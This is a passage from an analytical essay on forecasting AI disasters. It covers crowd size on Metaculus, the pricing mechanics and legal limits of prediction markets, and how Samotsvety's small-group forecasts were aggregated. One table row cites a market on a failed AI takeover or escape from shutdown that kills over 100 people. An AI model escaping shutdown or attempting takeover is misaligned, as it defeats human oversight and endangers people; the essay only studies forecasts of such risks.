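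If the estimate is right, going from 8 to 128 forecasters improves the score by 0.048. Dillon compares this to the difference between a well-calibrated forecast of 73% (one where such events happen 73% of the time) and a well-calibrated forecast of 82%. When he groups questions by number of forecasters, the scores don't improve steadily. Questions with 2 to 7 forecasters averaged 0.196, those with 16 to 22 averaged 0.198 and those with 91 to 127 averaged 0.133. The groups contain 825 questions in total, not 626, and Dillon doesn't explain the difference.

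Popular questions may be easier, so Dillon also followed individual questions as they gained forecasters. On 163 questions that ended up with 32 to 90 forecasters, the average score improved from 0.236 with two forecasters to 0.197 with eight and 0.179 with 32. Some of this gain probably came from news in the meantime. Dillon concluded that he would trust a forecast from 10 people about as much as one from 30. He found little sign that later forecasters copied earlier ones, since the spread of forecasts stayed about the same as more people joined.

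Drawing random groups of different sizes from the forecasters on one question also separates the effect of crowd size from the difficulty of the question. On questions with at least 150 forecasters, larger groups again do better on average, and their scores vary much less as the groups grow to about 30 people. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of a larger crowd, because a small random group often misses the newest and best-informed forecasts.

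These results don't carry over easily to AI catastrophes. All the forecasts covered periods of a year or less, and Dillon left out longer questions because he had earlier found Metaculus poorly calibrated on them. In part of his analysis, he also dropped questions with a community forecast below 10% or above 90%, which removes most rare events. The improvement of 0.012 can't be the same for rare events either, because a perfect forecast of 1% for an event with a 1% chance has an expected Brier score of only 0.0099. A larger crowd also cancels only errors that differ from person to person. If most people who answer questions about AI disasters are unusually worried about AI, adding more of the same people won't correct the forecast.

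The site's record on AI questions in general is modest. In its own review, Metaculus reported a Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions about AI and disputed a critic's claim that this was "near chance". Always answering 50% would score 0.25, and a well-calibrated forecaster who always said 71% would score about 0.206.

A few questions about AI disasters have already resolved. In 2023, the users dschwarz and will_aldred asked whether people would widely attribute an infrastructure disaster costing more than $1 billion in a G20 country to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The last community forecast, from 84 people, was 0.5%. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) covered a major attack that made important use of language models by the same deadline, and ended at 0.4% with 132 forecasters. Both questions resolved No, but the final forecasts were easy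 to make because almost no time was left for the events to happen.

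## Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi: betting on AI disasters

Forecasters on Metaculus risk only their score, while traders on a prediction market put up money and can profit by betting against a forecast they think is wrong. That incentive is much weaker for AI disasters than for elections, because a winning bet may take years to pay out or never pay out.

### How a price becomes a probability

A Yes contract pays $1 if an event happens, a No contract pays $1 if it doesn't, and the losing contract pays nothing. Suppose Yes costs 30 cents and No costs 70. Someone who puts the chance at 40% expects to gain 10 cents on each Yes contract, and their purchases push the Yes price up. Someone who puts it at 20% expects the same gain from No, and their purchases push the Yes price down. When the buying on both sides balances, people read the Yes price as the market's probability.

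This makes the price an aggregate of traders' views, weighted by how much each trader bets. In *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these exchanges in the United States, contrasts them with sports betting, where a gambling company usually sets the odds. The price can still differ from what traders believe. A company that would lose heavily in an AI crash might pay 35 cents for a contract it considers worth 30, as insurance.

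Manifold users bet with mana, play money that they can't exchange for cash. In April 2025, the site also ran some markets in "sweepcash", which winners could exchange for dollars minus a 5% fee. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money and are far larger. Together they handle billions of dollars of trades a month, according to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026). Manifold advertises that its prices are within 4 percentage points of the true probability on average, but it can check this only on questions that have resolved.

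### What it costs to move a price

In a small market, a trader may find nobody to bet against. An automated market maker solves this by selling contracts to anyone at a price set by a formula. The best-known formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson designed. Buying Yes until the price rises from p to q costs:

b ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

The constant b sets how much money it takes to move the price. With b = 100, moving it from 10% to 20% costs 100 × ln(0.9 / 0.8), or about 12 units. The buyer gets 81 contracts, and makes 69 units of profit if the event happens or loses 12 if it doesn't. These amounts are 100 times the change in the logarithmic score when a forecast moves from 10% to 20%. A trader who believes the probability is 20% therefore expects to profit most by moving the price to exactly 20%. But one mistaken person can also double the forecast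 with only 12 units, and it stays doubled until somebody else trades.

Manifold uses a different formula. Its market maker holds a pool of Y Yes contracts and N No contracts. In the simplest version, every trade keeps Y × N constant, and the probability is N / (Y + N). The full version adds an exponent so that a market can open at any probability with equal numbers of both contracts. In a simple pool that would hold 100 of each contract at 50%, moving the probability from 10% to 20% costs about 17 mana.

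The two formulas differ most near 0% and 100%. With settings that make prices near 50% equally hard to move under both, lowering a price from 5% to 1% by buying No costs 161 units under the logarithmic rule and 559 under Manifold's. If the event doesn't happen, the trader's profit is 4 units under the logarithmic rule and 13 under Manifold's. Both returns are below 3% and may take years to arrive, so traders have little reason to correct small probabilities that are too high.

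Polymarket and Kalshi instead match buyers with sellers who have posted offers. A thin market on these sites has few offers, so a modest purchase uses up the cheap ones.

### The Manifold series on AI disasters

A Manifold user called Scrooge McDuck created a series of markets on how many people a single AI disaster would kill before 2029, and a second series with a deadline of 2040. He explained in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* that existing markets on extinction traded "more like opinion polls" and that he wanted something easier to prove wrong. Plagues and wars follow a power law, with many small cases and a few enormous ones. He hoped the drop in price from each death toll to the next would show whether traders expected AI disasters to follow the same pattern.

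His rules require the AI to have made the decisions that led to the deaths, and to have done something most smart people would call malicious, reckless or poorly judged. An AI that correctly follows an authorised person's orders doesn't count.

In early 2025, the market price was 55% for at least 1,000 deaths before 2029 and 56% for at least 10,000. These prices break the coherence rule, since any disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000. Most markets in the series had fewer than 15 traders, with the exception of the one on 100,000 deaths, which had 28.

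In principle, traders could have made a guaranteed profit from this mistake. Yes on 1,000 deaths cost 55 and No on 10,000 cost 44, so a trader could buy both for 99 and receive at least 100 whatever happened. But the profit was only 1% over almost four years, and each purchase would have narrowed the gap. Under the logarithmic rule with b = 100, the gap would have closed after about two pairs of contracts. The total guaranteed profit was therefore a hundredth of a unit, which gave traders little reason to correct the mistake.

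The inconsistency between the two series was much larger. Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* listed the later series' prices in April 2025, and the price for at least 10,000 deaths before 2040 was only 36%. If both prices were available on the same day, a trader could have bought Yes for 2040 and No for 2029 for 80 and been sure of 100 by January 2029, a return of about 6% a year. The trader would have had to notice the gap and trust Scrooge McDuck to judge both markets the same way. He had not yet decided whether a pandemic from an AI-designed bioweapon would count, and he admitted that he had little time to work on the definitions.

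Within the 2040 series, prices fell steadily from 78% for 100 deaths to 7% for a billion. These prices implied that a disaster ten million times as deadly was about one-eleventh as likely. Some traders may really have expected AI disasters to be that extreme. However, the market on ten million deaths had only nine traders, and because it is expensive to push a small probability lower, prices would also fall less steeply as the death toll rose.

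More recent prices are no easier to reconcile. In the table below, the first four rows come from Manifold's *Will AI be directly responsible for causing an accident*, *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* and *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause*. The last two come from the tracking site Accrue's pages on the markets' creators, *Daniel Eth* and *James Dillard*.

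| Event | Deadline | Price | Traders | Date of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI directly causes an accident that kills 500 | 2028 | 21% | 6 | December 2025 |
| A report blames AI for 1,000 deaths | End of 2035 | 73% | 6 | February 2026 |
| Rogue AI causes 1 million deaths | 2050 | 36% | 8 | February 2026 |
| Rogue AI causes 1 million deaths | 2100 | 78% | 8 | February 2026 |
| Failed AI takeover or escape from shutdown kills over 100 | 2050 | 27% | 54 | June 2026 |
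| AI wipes out humanity | 2100 | 14% | 814 | June 2026 |

The wording explains some of the differences. The 73% market covers misuse as well as accidents, and it resolves Yes if a major newspaper reports an official finding. The market on failed takeovers leaves out successful ones. But the 78% for a million deaths comes from only eight traders, while the same site's most popular market on AI doom has a hundred times as many.

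### Bets on extinction

A Yes bet on human extinction can never pay, because nobody would be left to collect. Traders who want a profit can only bet No, whatever they believe. Manifold users have even priced extinction from any cause below extinction from AI alone, as a commenter on the any-cause market noticed.

The same problem affects markets on disasters that would leave some people alive. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* had seven traders and a price of 5%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who considers extinction very likely, commented that most disasters of this kind would kill everyone. In his view, the market covered only the case in which AI killed half a billion people and Manifold could still settle the bets.

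Suppose a trader gives a 20% chance that AI will kill more than 5% of humanity, including a 15% chance that it will kill everyone. Winnings are worthless after extinction, so the trader considers only two outcomes, a survivable disaster at 5% and no disaster at 80%. The fair price is then 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%, which is less than a third of the trader's 20% estimate.

Yudkowsky tried to avoid the problem with a market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030. The market becomes void in 2027, and everyone gets their stake back. Until then, traders can profit from changes in the price. Someone who buys Yes at 13% and sells at 20% gains about half their stake, even if they think the true risk is zero. The price therefore measures what traders expect other traders to pay before 2027. That expectation may depend on real news about AI, but no outcome corrects the price towards the true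 risk. Trading profits are also temporary, because voiding a market cancels them, as a user complained on Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*.

In 2025, the price on Yudkowsky's market was 13%, compared with 5% on a conventional Manifold market with the same deadline. The conventional market rewards only No bets, which could have pushed its price down. Yudkowsky's followers may also have been more likely to find his market and bet Yes. The prices alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The price of extinction was 12–13% on conventional markets with deadlines of 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150. It is more likely that few people cared to trade on such distant dates than that the danger almost disappears after 2060.

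Another approach is to bet on something people will be alive to observe. In *AI doom markets*, Kendiukhov describes creating a market on whether Yudkowsky would ever claim to be more than 50% sure that AI would kill everyone within a year. This market can pay out, but it forecasts Yudkowsky's opinion rather than extinction.

A private bet can also pay the pessimist in advance. Under terms published by Econlib (2017), the economist Bryan Caplan would give Yudkowsky $100 immediately. Yudkowsky would owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that didn't share human goals had ended the world by 1 January 2030. This amounts to a 13-year loan at 5.5% a year above inflation, which Yudkowsky repays only if the world survives. Someone who would otherwise borrow at that rate could accept the bet without fearing AI at all. Someone who could borrow at 2% above inflation would need to put the chance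 of doom above 35% for the bet to be worthwhile. Readers can therefore infer a probability from the terms only if they know the rate at which the pessimist could otherwise borrow.

Scrooge McDuck rejects a related argument, which he attributes to the economist Tyler Cowen, that people who sincerely expect doom should take on debt. Large debts are ruinous if the world survives, which most people who worry about AI think is possible.

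### The cost of waiting

A bet ties up money until the deadline. If traders want to earn 5% a year, a guaranteed dollar in four years is worth 1 / 1.05⁴ today, or about 82 cents. Suppose everyone knows that a disaster has almost no chance of happening in those four years, but Yes costs 18 cents and No costs 82. Buying No would earn about 5% a year, so traders have no reason to pay more for it, and the market's implied probability of disaster can stay at 18%.

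Buyers of Yes have to wait too. If the true chance is 10%, they would pay at most 8 cents for Yes, and buyers of No would pay at most 74 cents. Any Yes price between 8 and 26 cents could last, because neither side can expect to earn 5% a year at those prices. The range is wider when the contract has longer to run. For a near-zero risk, its upper end is about 5 cents with one year left, 39 cents with ten years left and 97 cents for a contract that runs from now to 2100.

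Paying interest on the money in open bets reduces the problem. If that interest is 4% a year, traders who want 5% need only one more percentage point a year from the bet itself, so the market's probability for a near-zero risk four years away can't stay much above 4%. Kalshi began paying interest on cash and open positions in 2024. Polymarket's market on whether JD Vance will win the 2028 presidential election pays 4%, according to Nuño Sempere's *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*. Dollar interest doesn't help on Manifold, where people bet mana. Scrooge McDuck points out that even people betting No on extinction can earn more elsewhere on the site.

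### Real-money contracts and American law

Neither Polymarket nor Kalshi appears to list a contract on mass deaths caused by AI. Their AI contracts mostly concern technology and business. The closest to a disaster is Kalshi's market on the "Citrini scenario", named after a research firm that described how heavy investment in AI could lead to high unemployment and a stock market crash in 2027. Traders first put the chance of this happening before July 2028 at about 10%. By March 2026 they put it above 30% and had traded more than $14 million, according to Kalshi. Meanwhile, Stephen Grugett, one of Manifold's founders, was testing MNX, a real-money exchange for bets on AI benchmarks and the price of computing power, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 423*.

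Exchanges have been wary of bets on mass death. 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026* describes a market that attracted close to $1 million of trades in a few hours before Polymarket removed both the market and its public record.

American law allows the CFTC to block contracts that involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming if it finds them contrary to the public interest. In 2011, the CFTC told exchanges not to list any contracts in these categories, but it didn't define the categories. According to the law firm Cahill, nearly every attempt to apply the rule led to a dispute. Exchanges can still list most new contracts without prior approval by certifying that they comply with the law, as the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* explains.

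On 4 December 2026, the CFTC approved a rule for reviewing certain event contracts, which takes effect 60 days after official publication. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) reports that the rule bans no category automatically, but that the CFTC expects to reject the overwhelming majority of contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war. The CFTC has ten days from listing to open a review, must send the exchange its concerns by day 15 and can issue a final order by day 90. If it issues no order, the contract can stay listed.

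Death is not on the list, so a contract on patients killed by a faulty medical AI would seem to fall outside the rule, unless its payment depended on whether somebody had broken the law. A contract that also counted terrorist attacks planned with AI would depend partly on terrorism. An exchange could exclude such attacks to satisfy the CFTC, but the contract's price would then omit one of the main ways people fear AI could kill on a large scale.

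Traders can easily overlook exclusions like this. Under its terms, Kalshi did not pay out on the death of Iran's leader Ali Khamenei, according to beSpacific's *Polymarket hosts a future hellscape* (2026).

### Judges and insiders

A Kalshi staff member decides how a disputed question resolves. Polymarket leaves the decision to a vote by owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA, and those on the losing side forfeit some of their holdings, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains. The penalty gives voters a reason to vote as they expect others to, even when they might think the rules support a different answer. This could happen in a dispute over whether AI "caused" a disaster.

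On Manifold, the creator usually decides. Manifold's *10. The first real AI safety incident will occur* was an exception, because its creator left the decision to Rob Toews, the Forbes columnist whose prediction for 2025 it copied. The price was 40%, with 18 traders. One of them wrote that he would gladly have bet it down to 20% if Toews had not been judging his own prediction, so for this trader half of the price came from doubts about the judge. He set stricter rules for his own market, *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?*

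The wording on financial losses causes similar problems. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap, capable model in January 2025, technology shares lost about $1 trillion in value. Two Manifold markets on AI disasters did not explicitly exclude such losses, although their creators probably did not mean to count them. The market on $1 billion of losses counts only direct damage and values each death at $10 million, so 100 deaths are enough to reach the threshold. Its creator planned to void any year that had only borderline cases.

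Some traders know the answer before everyone else. Fortune reported that one Polymarket user made more than $400,000 by betting on the capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro within 24 hours of the military operation. In 2023, trades on Manifold revealed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI a few days before its release. Insider trading can make a price more accurate, and an employee who bet on an unreported accident at an AI company would be warning the public. But it discourages other traders, who risk losing to someone with secret information, and it encourages companies to share less. An employee who could also cause the accident would be a greater danger. Under the new rule, the CFTC will consider manipulation and the misuse of confidential information when it reviews a contract.

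### Sempere's proposal

Nuño Sempere leads Sentinel, a small team that forecasts large-scale risks. He suggests creating 100 questions about the future of AI on Polymarket and funding each with $1 million of liquidity, which is money available to take the other side of people's bets. He argues that having money at stake would make both sceptics and enthusiasts revise their views, and that everyone could see the result.

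He also wants to connect forecasts to action. A donor could promise $100 million to respond to an AI-enabled cyberattack that caused more than $1 billion in damage, and release the money in stages as the forecast reached 5%, 50% and 75%. Even a donor who thought such an attack impossible could promise this, since they would never expect to pay.

A million dollars would make a price much harder to move. If a market maker used the logarithmic rule, started at 50% and could lose at most that amount, b would be about 1.44 million, and moving the price from 10% to 20% would cost about $170,000. Polymarket relies on traders' posted offers and would not follow this formula exactly, but people with good information could earn far more there than on Manifold.

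But more money would not make bets on extinction informative. A reader of Sempere's essay asked why anyone would put real money on a position "they literally cannot win", and added that the prices would leave out the most likely cause of a large fall in population. Contracts on smaller, observable harms, such as Sempere's example of a cyberattack, avoid this objection.

Sempere thinks good forecasts may be possible only a few years ahead in geopolitics, and less far ahead in AI. He also thinks a list of 100 questions could miss the real threat, partly because attackers avoid the methods that defenders have prepared for. He therefore recommends spending on rapid response as well. He doesn't consider the Polymarket plan the most efficient use of $100 million, and would rather give smaller sums to selected forecasting organisations.

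Automatic payments also give people a reason to manipulate the price. With b at 1.44 million, raising a forecast from 2% to 5% would cost about $45,000, a small sum for anyone who hoped to receive part of the $100 million. Other traders might not correct the price. Even with 4% interest, a trader who put the chance at 2% and wanted to earn 5% a year would have no reason to bet against a price of 5% on a four-year contract.

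## Samotsvety: what six forecasts can and cannot show

Samotsvety is a small group of forecasters with strong records in forecasting competitions. Unlike Metaculus and Manifold, it is not open to everyone. In October 2024, seven members estimated the probability that various catastrophes would directly kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years. Nuño Sempere gave forecasts and wrote up the results, partly for Sentinel, which shares members with Samotsvety and updates its forecasts weekly.

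The group published six forecasts for AI (10%, 1%, 40%, 16%, 2% and 35%) and an aggregate of 9.7%. The aggregate put AI below war (23%), natural pandemics (22%) and "the unexpected" (21%), but above climate change (2.5%) and asteroid impacts (0.02%).

The same deaths could count under several headings. If an army used an AI-invented biological weapon in a third world war, the victims would count towards AI, biological weapons and the war. One forecaster assumed that AI-powered wars would count as AI, while another didn't know whether AI-caused wars would. Part of the gap between 1% and 40% may therefore come from different readings of the question.

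The forecasters also had no base rate for AI. For natural pandemics, they counted four in the past hundred years that were deadly enough, which implies a chance of 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 33.5%, for the next ten years. Their pandemic forecasts ranged from 10% to 30%, a factor of three, while the highest AI forecast was forty times the lowest.

One forecaster split the AI question into two cases. They put the chance of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, at about 40% within ten years. They then gave a 70% chance of a million deaths if it arrived and 20% if it didn't:

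0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40

The result matches the highest of the six forecasts. The calculation makes the reasoning easier to check, but all three inputs are judgements.

### Mean, median or geometric mean of odds

The six forecasts add up to 104%, so their mean is 17.3%. The middle two are 10% and 16%, so the median is 13%. The geometric mean of odds takes more steps to calculate.

| Forecast | Odds | Logarithm of odds |
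|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | −4.60 |
| 2% | 0.020 | −3.89 |
| 10% | 0.111 | −2.20 |
| 16% | 0.190 | −1.66 |
| 35% | 0.538 | −0.62 |
| 40% | 0.667 | −0.41 |

The logarithms average −2.23. Converting back gives odds of e^−2.23, or 0.108, and a probability of 0.108 / 1.108, or 9.7%. Samotsvety's entry for AI describes the method as a geometric mean of probabilities, but that would give 8.7%.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that the mean is the right choice if one forecaster has the correct answer and nobody knows which. The mean also suits decisions about spending on prevention, because the expected number of deaths is proportional to the probability.

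Averaging odds can also produce probabilities that don't sum to 100%. The essay gives an example with three experts and three events, exactly one of which will happen. Each expert gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. The mean of their probabilities gives each event a third, as it should. The geometric mean of odds gives each 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%.

A related objection is that the geometric mean of odds is too low if the six forecasters disagree because each has described a different possible world. Suppose AI is equally likely to be very dangerous, with a 40% chance of killing a million people, or fairly safe, with a 1% chance. The overall risk is 20.5%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 7.6%.

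The reply is that a careful forecaster has already averaged over the possible worlds, as the one who considered superintelligence did. A low forecast then suggests that the forecaster knows something reassuring, and an aggregate should reflect that. If the 1% forecast had been 0.01%, the mean would have fallen only from 17.3% to 17.2%, while the geometric mean of odds would have fallen from 9.7% to 4.8%.

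The geometric mean of odds also handles new evidence consistently. If some news triples everyone's odds, the group's aggregate rises from 9.7% to 24.4%, whether the forecasters update individually or somebody updates the aggregate. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities gives 33% if the forecasters update individually and 39% if somebody updates the aggregate.

In the discussion below the essay, a commenter described a simulation of experts who see the same stream of evidence but stop watching at different, random times. Those who watched longer tended to make more extreme forecasts, and averaging the log-odds was more accurate than averaging the probabilities. The same commenter added that the median and the average of log-odds were consistently more accurate than the mean on Metaculus' yes-or-no questions. Another commenter imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery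 at one in 100 million and a tenth who puts it at one in ten. The mean of their forecasts is 1%, which would make a cheap ticket seem worth buying.

Sensitivity to low forecasts is a weakness if the low forecaster is careless. Samotsvety's three forecasts for an alien invasion were 0.1%, 0.0001% and 0.00000025%. The published aggregate was 0.00014%, and their mean is about 250 times as high. Few people could defend the difference between the two lowest forecasts with evidence, but it greatly affects the aggregate.

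The median limits the influence of careless answers at either end. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes a distortion that the median also avoids. A person whose considered view is 1% can err downwards by at most one percentage point but upwards by many, so random errors pull the mean towards 50%. The median stays in place as long as errors in both directions are equally common. With six forecasts, however, the median depends only on the middle two, so the 40% forecast could have been 99% without changing it.

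The choice between 9.7% and 17.3% depends mostly on whether the people who answered 1% and 2% knew something the others didn't. The published comments give little evidence either way. One cites Metaculus for a 5% chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, and for an estimate that half of all catastrophes will happen by 2035. Multiplying the two gives a 2.5% chance by 2035, but of a disaster hundreds of times as deadly as the one in the question.

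### Leaving out one forecaster

Any one of the six forecasters might not have taken part, so the table shows what the aggregates would have been without each of them in turn.

| Forecast left out | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3% | 13% | 9.7% |
| 1% | 20.6% | 16% | 14.7% |
| 2% | 20.4% | 16% | 13.1% |
| 10% | 18.8% | 16% | 9.7% |
| 16% | 17.6% | 10% | 8.8% |
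| 35% | 13.8% | 10% | 7.2% |
| 40% | 12.8% | 10% | 7.0% |

The group's aggregate could have been anywhere from 7% to 15%, depending on who was absent. A seventh forecast of 0.1% would have lowered it to 5.2%, and one of 60% would have raised it to 13.6%.

This seems to have happened with the group's forecast for a third world war. The detailed entry lists four forecasts (10%, 10%, 40% and 12%) and an aggregate of 15%. The summary table gives an aggregate of 12% and a range that starts at 5%. One additional forecast of 5% would explain both differences.

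A confidence interval gives another measure of the uncertainty. The logarithms of the six odds have an average of −2.23 and a standard deviation of 1.71, so the standard error of the average is 1.71/√6, or 0.70. With so few forecasts, a 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors to each side, using the t-distribution to allow for the standard deviation being an estimate. The interval is therefore −2.23 ± 1.79, or from about 2% to 39% as probabilities.

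This calculation assumes that the six people are independent, random draws from a larger population of similar forecasters, and that the population's log odds are normally distributed. The first assumption is certainly wrong, since the forecasters belong to the same group, and six numbers are too few to check the second. Even if both were true, the interval would only show what the aggregate might be if thousands of similar people had answered, not the range of the true risk. A hundred forecasters who disagreed as much as these six would narrow the interval to between about 7% and 13%, but all hundred could be wrong in the same direction.

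### Variation within one person

The calculations so far treat each person's forecast as fixed, but one forecaster wrote, "I oscillate a bunch between 0.2% and 20%", and wondered about polling themselves and averaging the answers. The result would depend on how they averaged. The mean of 0.2% and 20% is 10.1%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 2.2%.

Samotsvety doesn't identify which forecast this person submitted. If it was the 1% forecast, the group's aggregate would have been 7.6% had this person given their most optimistic answer, 0.2%, and 15.5% had they given their most worried, 20%. Whichever forecast it was, moving from the lower answer to the higher one would multiply the group's odds by 2.2.

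Baron and colleagues list this kind of variation as a source of random error in forecasts. A person may have a stable feeling that something is unlikely but turn it into a different number each time they are asked. The problem is worse for small probabilities because few people have a clear sense of the difference between 0.2% and 2%. Asking the same person on several days and averaging the answers would cancel some of this error.

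The forecaster may instead have been switching between two views of the future, such as one in which superintelligence arrives soon and one in which it doesn't. If so, their answers to the same question, asked repeatedly, would form two clusters rather than scatter randomly around a single value. The right forecast would be the mean of the two clusters, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each view is.

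### Shared information

Because averaging cancels only the errors that forecasters don't share, six forecasts from similar people are worth less than six independent ones. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, which is the number of independent forecasters whose average would be equally precise. For n forecasters whose errors have the same variance and a correlation of r between each pair, it is:

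n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.5, the six forecasters count as 6 / 3.5, or about 1.7 independent ones. As the number of forecasters grows, the effective sample size approaches 1 / r, where r is the correlation, so at 0.5 it can't exceed 2.

| Correlation between errors | Six forecasters count as | A hundred count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 100 | None |
| 0.2 | 3 | 4.8 | 5 |
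| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Nobody knows how correlated the forecasters' errors are on the AI question. Measuring the correlation would require many resolved questions of the same kind. The wide spread of the six forecasts doesn't show that the correlation is low, because a shared error moves everyone's log-odds by the same amount and leaves the spread unchanged.

If the six forecasters' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval would be 2.6 times as wide on the log-odds scale. The spread among their forecasts would reflect only half of the variance in their errors, and averaging would not reduce the other half. If the shared error was equally likely to be upward or downward, the interval for the best forecast anyone could make with the available information would run from 0.1% to 93%.

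The six forecasters shared some information. They belong to the same group, and their write-up links to the group's earlier forecasts on AI risk. At least one of them used Metaculus' forecasts as a starting point, so anyone who treats Samotsvety and Metaculus as independent sources is counting some of the same opinions twice.

### Who answers the question

Six forecasters with correlated errors provide less information than six independent ones, and selection can bias their aggregate even if their errors are independent. Suppose half of all good forecasters put the risk at 20% and half put it at 1%. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 4.8%. Now suppose the forecasters at 20% are more likely to join a group that studies catastrophes. If they make up five of its six members, the group's aggregate is 12.8%.

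Sempere's write-up suggests that the forecasters belong to a community with particular concerns. He remarked on how neglected war was "in our circles", although it topped their table. The group may also include people who are unusually doubtful about AI risk, since its lowest forecast is 1%, so the direction of any bias is unclear. Members found some questions more interesting than others, and the number of forecasts varies between topics. If the people most worried about AI were also the keenest to answer the AI question, the aggregate would be too high even as a summary of the group's own opinion.

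A reply in the forum discussion *how likely are various precursors of existential risk* called the exercise "pretty casual" and said that one could imagine a version with 10 or 100 times as much work. More work could correct misreadings of the question and careless numbers, but the same forecasters would still be answering.

### Small groups of proven forecasters

On ordinary questions, a few well-chosen people can be more accurate than a large crowd. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) used experiments and archival data to study groups of 3 to 6 experts. A group's average judgement was almost certain to be more accurate than its best member's, and it regularly beat the average of much larger crowds.

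*Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) tested larger elite groups in a forecasting tournament run for American intelligence agencies. Forecasters who finished in the top 2% of their section in one season joined elite teams the next. In the fourth season, 139 elite forecasters and 430 others answered 136 questions. The elite group's aggregate Brier score was 0.156, 23% better than the others' 0.203. These scores run from 0 to 2, so they are twice what the formula used earlier for AI forecasts would give.

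The elite forecasters kept their advantage when the researchers used fewer of them. They drew random pairs of elite teams, with 24 to 28 forecasters per pair, and took the simple mean of their forecasts. These pairs scored 0.176 on average, compared with 0.166 for all ten teams and 0.228 for the simple mean of more than 300 ordinary forecasters. All ten pairs tested also beat the 0.203 that the larger crowd scored with the best available aggregation method. On Metaculus, too, adding forecasters beyond about ten seemed to make little difference. However, Atanasov and colleagues tested no group as small as six.

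They also found that both crowds were about equally well calibrated. The elite crowd did better because it gave higher probabilities to events that happened and lower ones to events that didn't. This skill is useful on 136 varied questions, where a forecaster can look for news on each. It is unclear how much it helps with a single question about technology that doesn't exist yet.

The tournament questions stayed open for a median of 82 days, while Samotsvety's question covers ten years. Tournament forecasters also received scores and could learn from their mistakes. Even so, the rankings of ordinary forecasters in the tournament's polls were only moderately stable, with a correlation of 0.38 between one season and the next (1 would mean an identical order). This suggests that a good record is partly luck, even on short-term questions.

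### Pushing the aggregate away from 50%

An average of good forecasts is often too cautious. Researchers correct this by extremizing, which means moving the aggregate p further from 50%. The usual formula raises the odds to a power a:

extremized probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

If a is 1, the forecast stays the same. If a is 1.5, an aggregate of 80% becomes 89%. An aggregate of 10% has odds of 1/9, which become 1/27, so the probability falls to 3.6%.

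Moving the average forecast further from 50% often improves it because forecasters have different information. Suppose six people start from 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that raises their forecast to 60%. Their average is 60%, but someone who had all six pieces would multiply the odds by 1.5 six times and reach 92%. If all six had read the same report, 60% would already be correct. Baron and colleagues argue that each forecaster stays closer to 50% because they know they are missing information, and that the group as a whole is missing less.

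They tested this with almost 2,000 volunteers in the first season of the same tournament, using 80 questions with two possible answers. For people who considered themselves relatively expert on a question, the best exponent for the median forecast was 1.78, which improved the Brier score from 0.176 to 0.160. For less expert people, the best exponent for the mean forecast was 3.08, which improved the score from 0.196 to 0.139. The self-rated experts' forecasts needed less extremizing, presumably because they felt they were missing less information. For the fourth season, Atanasov and colleagues set the exponent at 1.32 for elite teams and 1.5 for the others, based on results from earlier seasons.

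All these exponents come from questions with known answers. Baron and colleagues report that on some later data the best exponent was below 1, because the forecasts were already too extreme. They also left out one question that seemed misleading, on which the mean forecast was on the wrong side of 50%. Extremizing makes a forecast worse exactly when it is on the wrong side of 50%, as a 10% forecast of an AI disaster would be if the disaster happened.

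Changing the forecast from 10% to 3.6% improves the logarithmic score by 0.07 if the disaster doesn't happen and worsens it by 1.03 if it does. The change therefore improves the expected score only if the true chance of disaster, which the forecasters were trying to estimate, is below about 6.3%. Someone using the forecast to plan precautions would also lower their estimate of expected deaths by almost two thirds without having learned anything new about AI.

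Samotsvety published its aggregate without extremizing it, and there are good reasons for that. Its members share information, so their forecasts contain less independent evidence than those of strangers. Baron and colleagues also expect questions to need less extremizing when they involve more uncertainty that no available information could remove, and a ten-year question about AI involves a great deal of it.

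The formula also assumes that forecasters start from 50% and move away from it as they learn more. This is reasonable for an election with two candidates but not for a rare disaster. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example of two experts who have independent evidence and both arrive at 25%. Their combined evidence justifies a forecast of 10% if they started from 50%, but 50% if they started from 10%.

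Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, look for a way to combine experts' estimates that performs well even if an adversary chooses what each expert knows. They assume, roughly, that each additional expert adds less new information than the one before. Their method takes the average estimate and multiplies its distance from the experts' common starting point by a factor that depends on the number of experts and is about 1.56 for six. The result applies to averages of numerical estimates, so using it on log-odds is an extrapolation.

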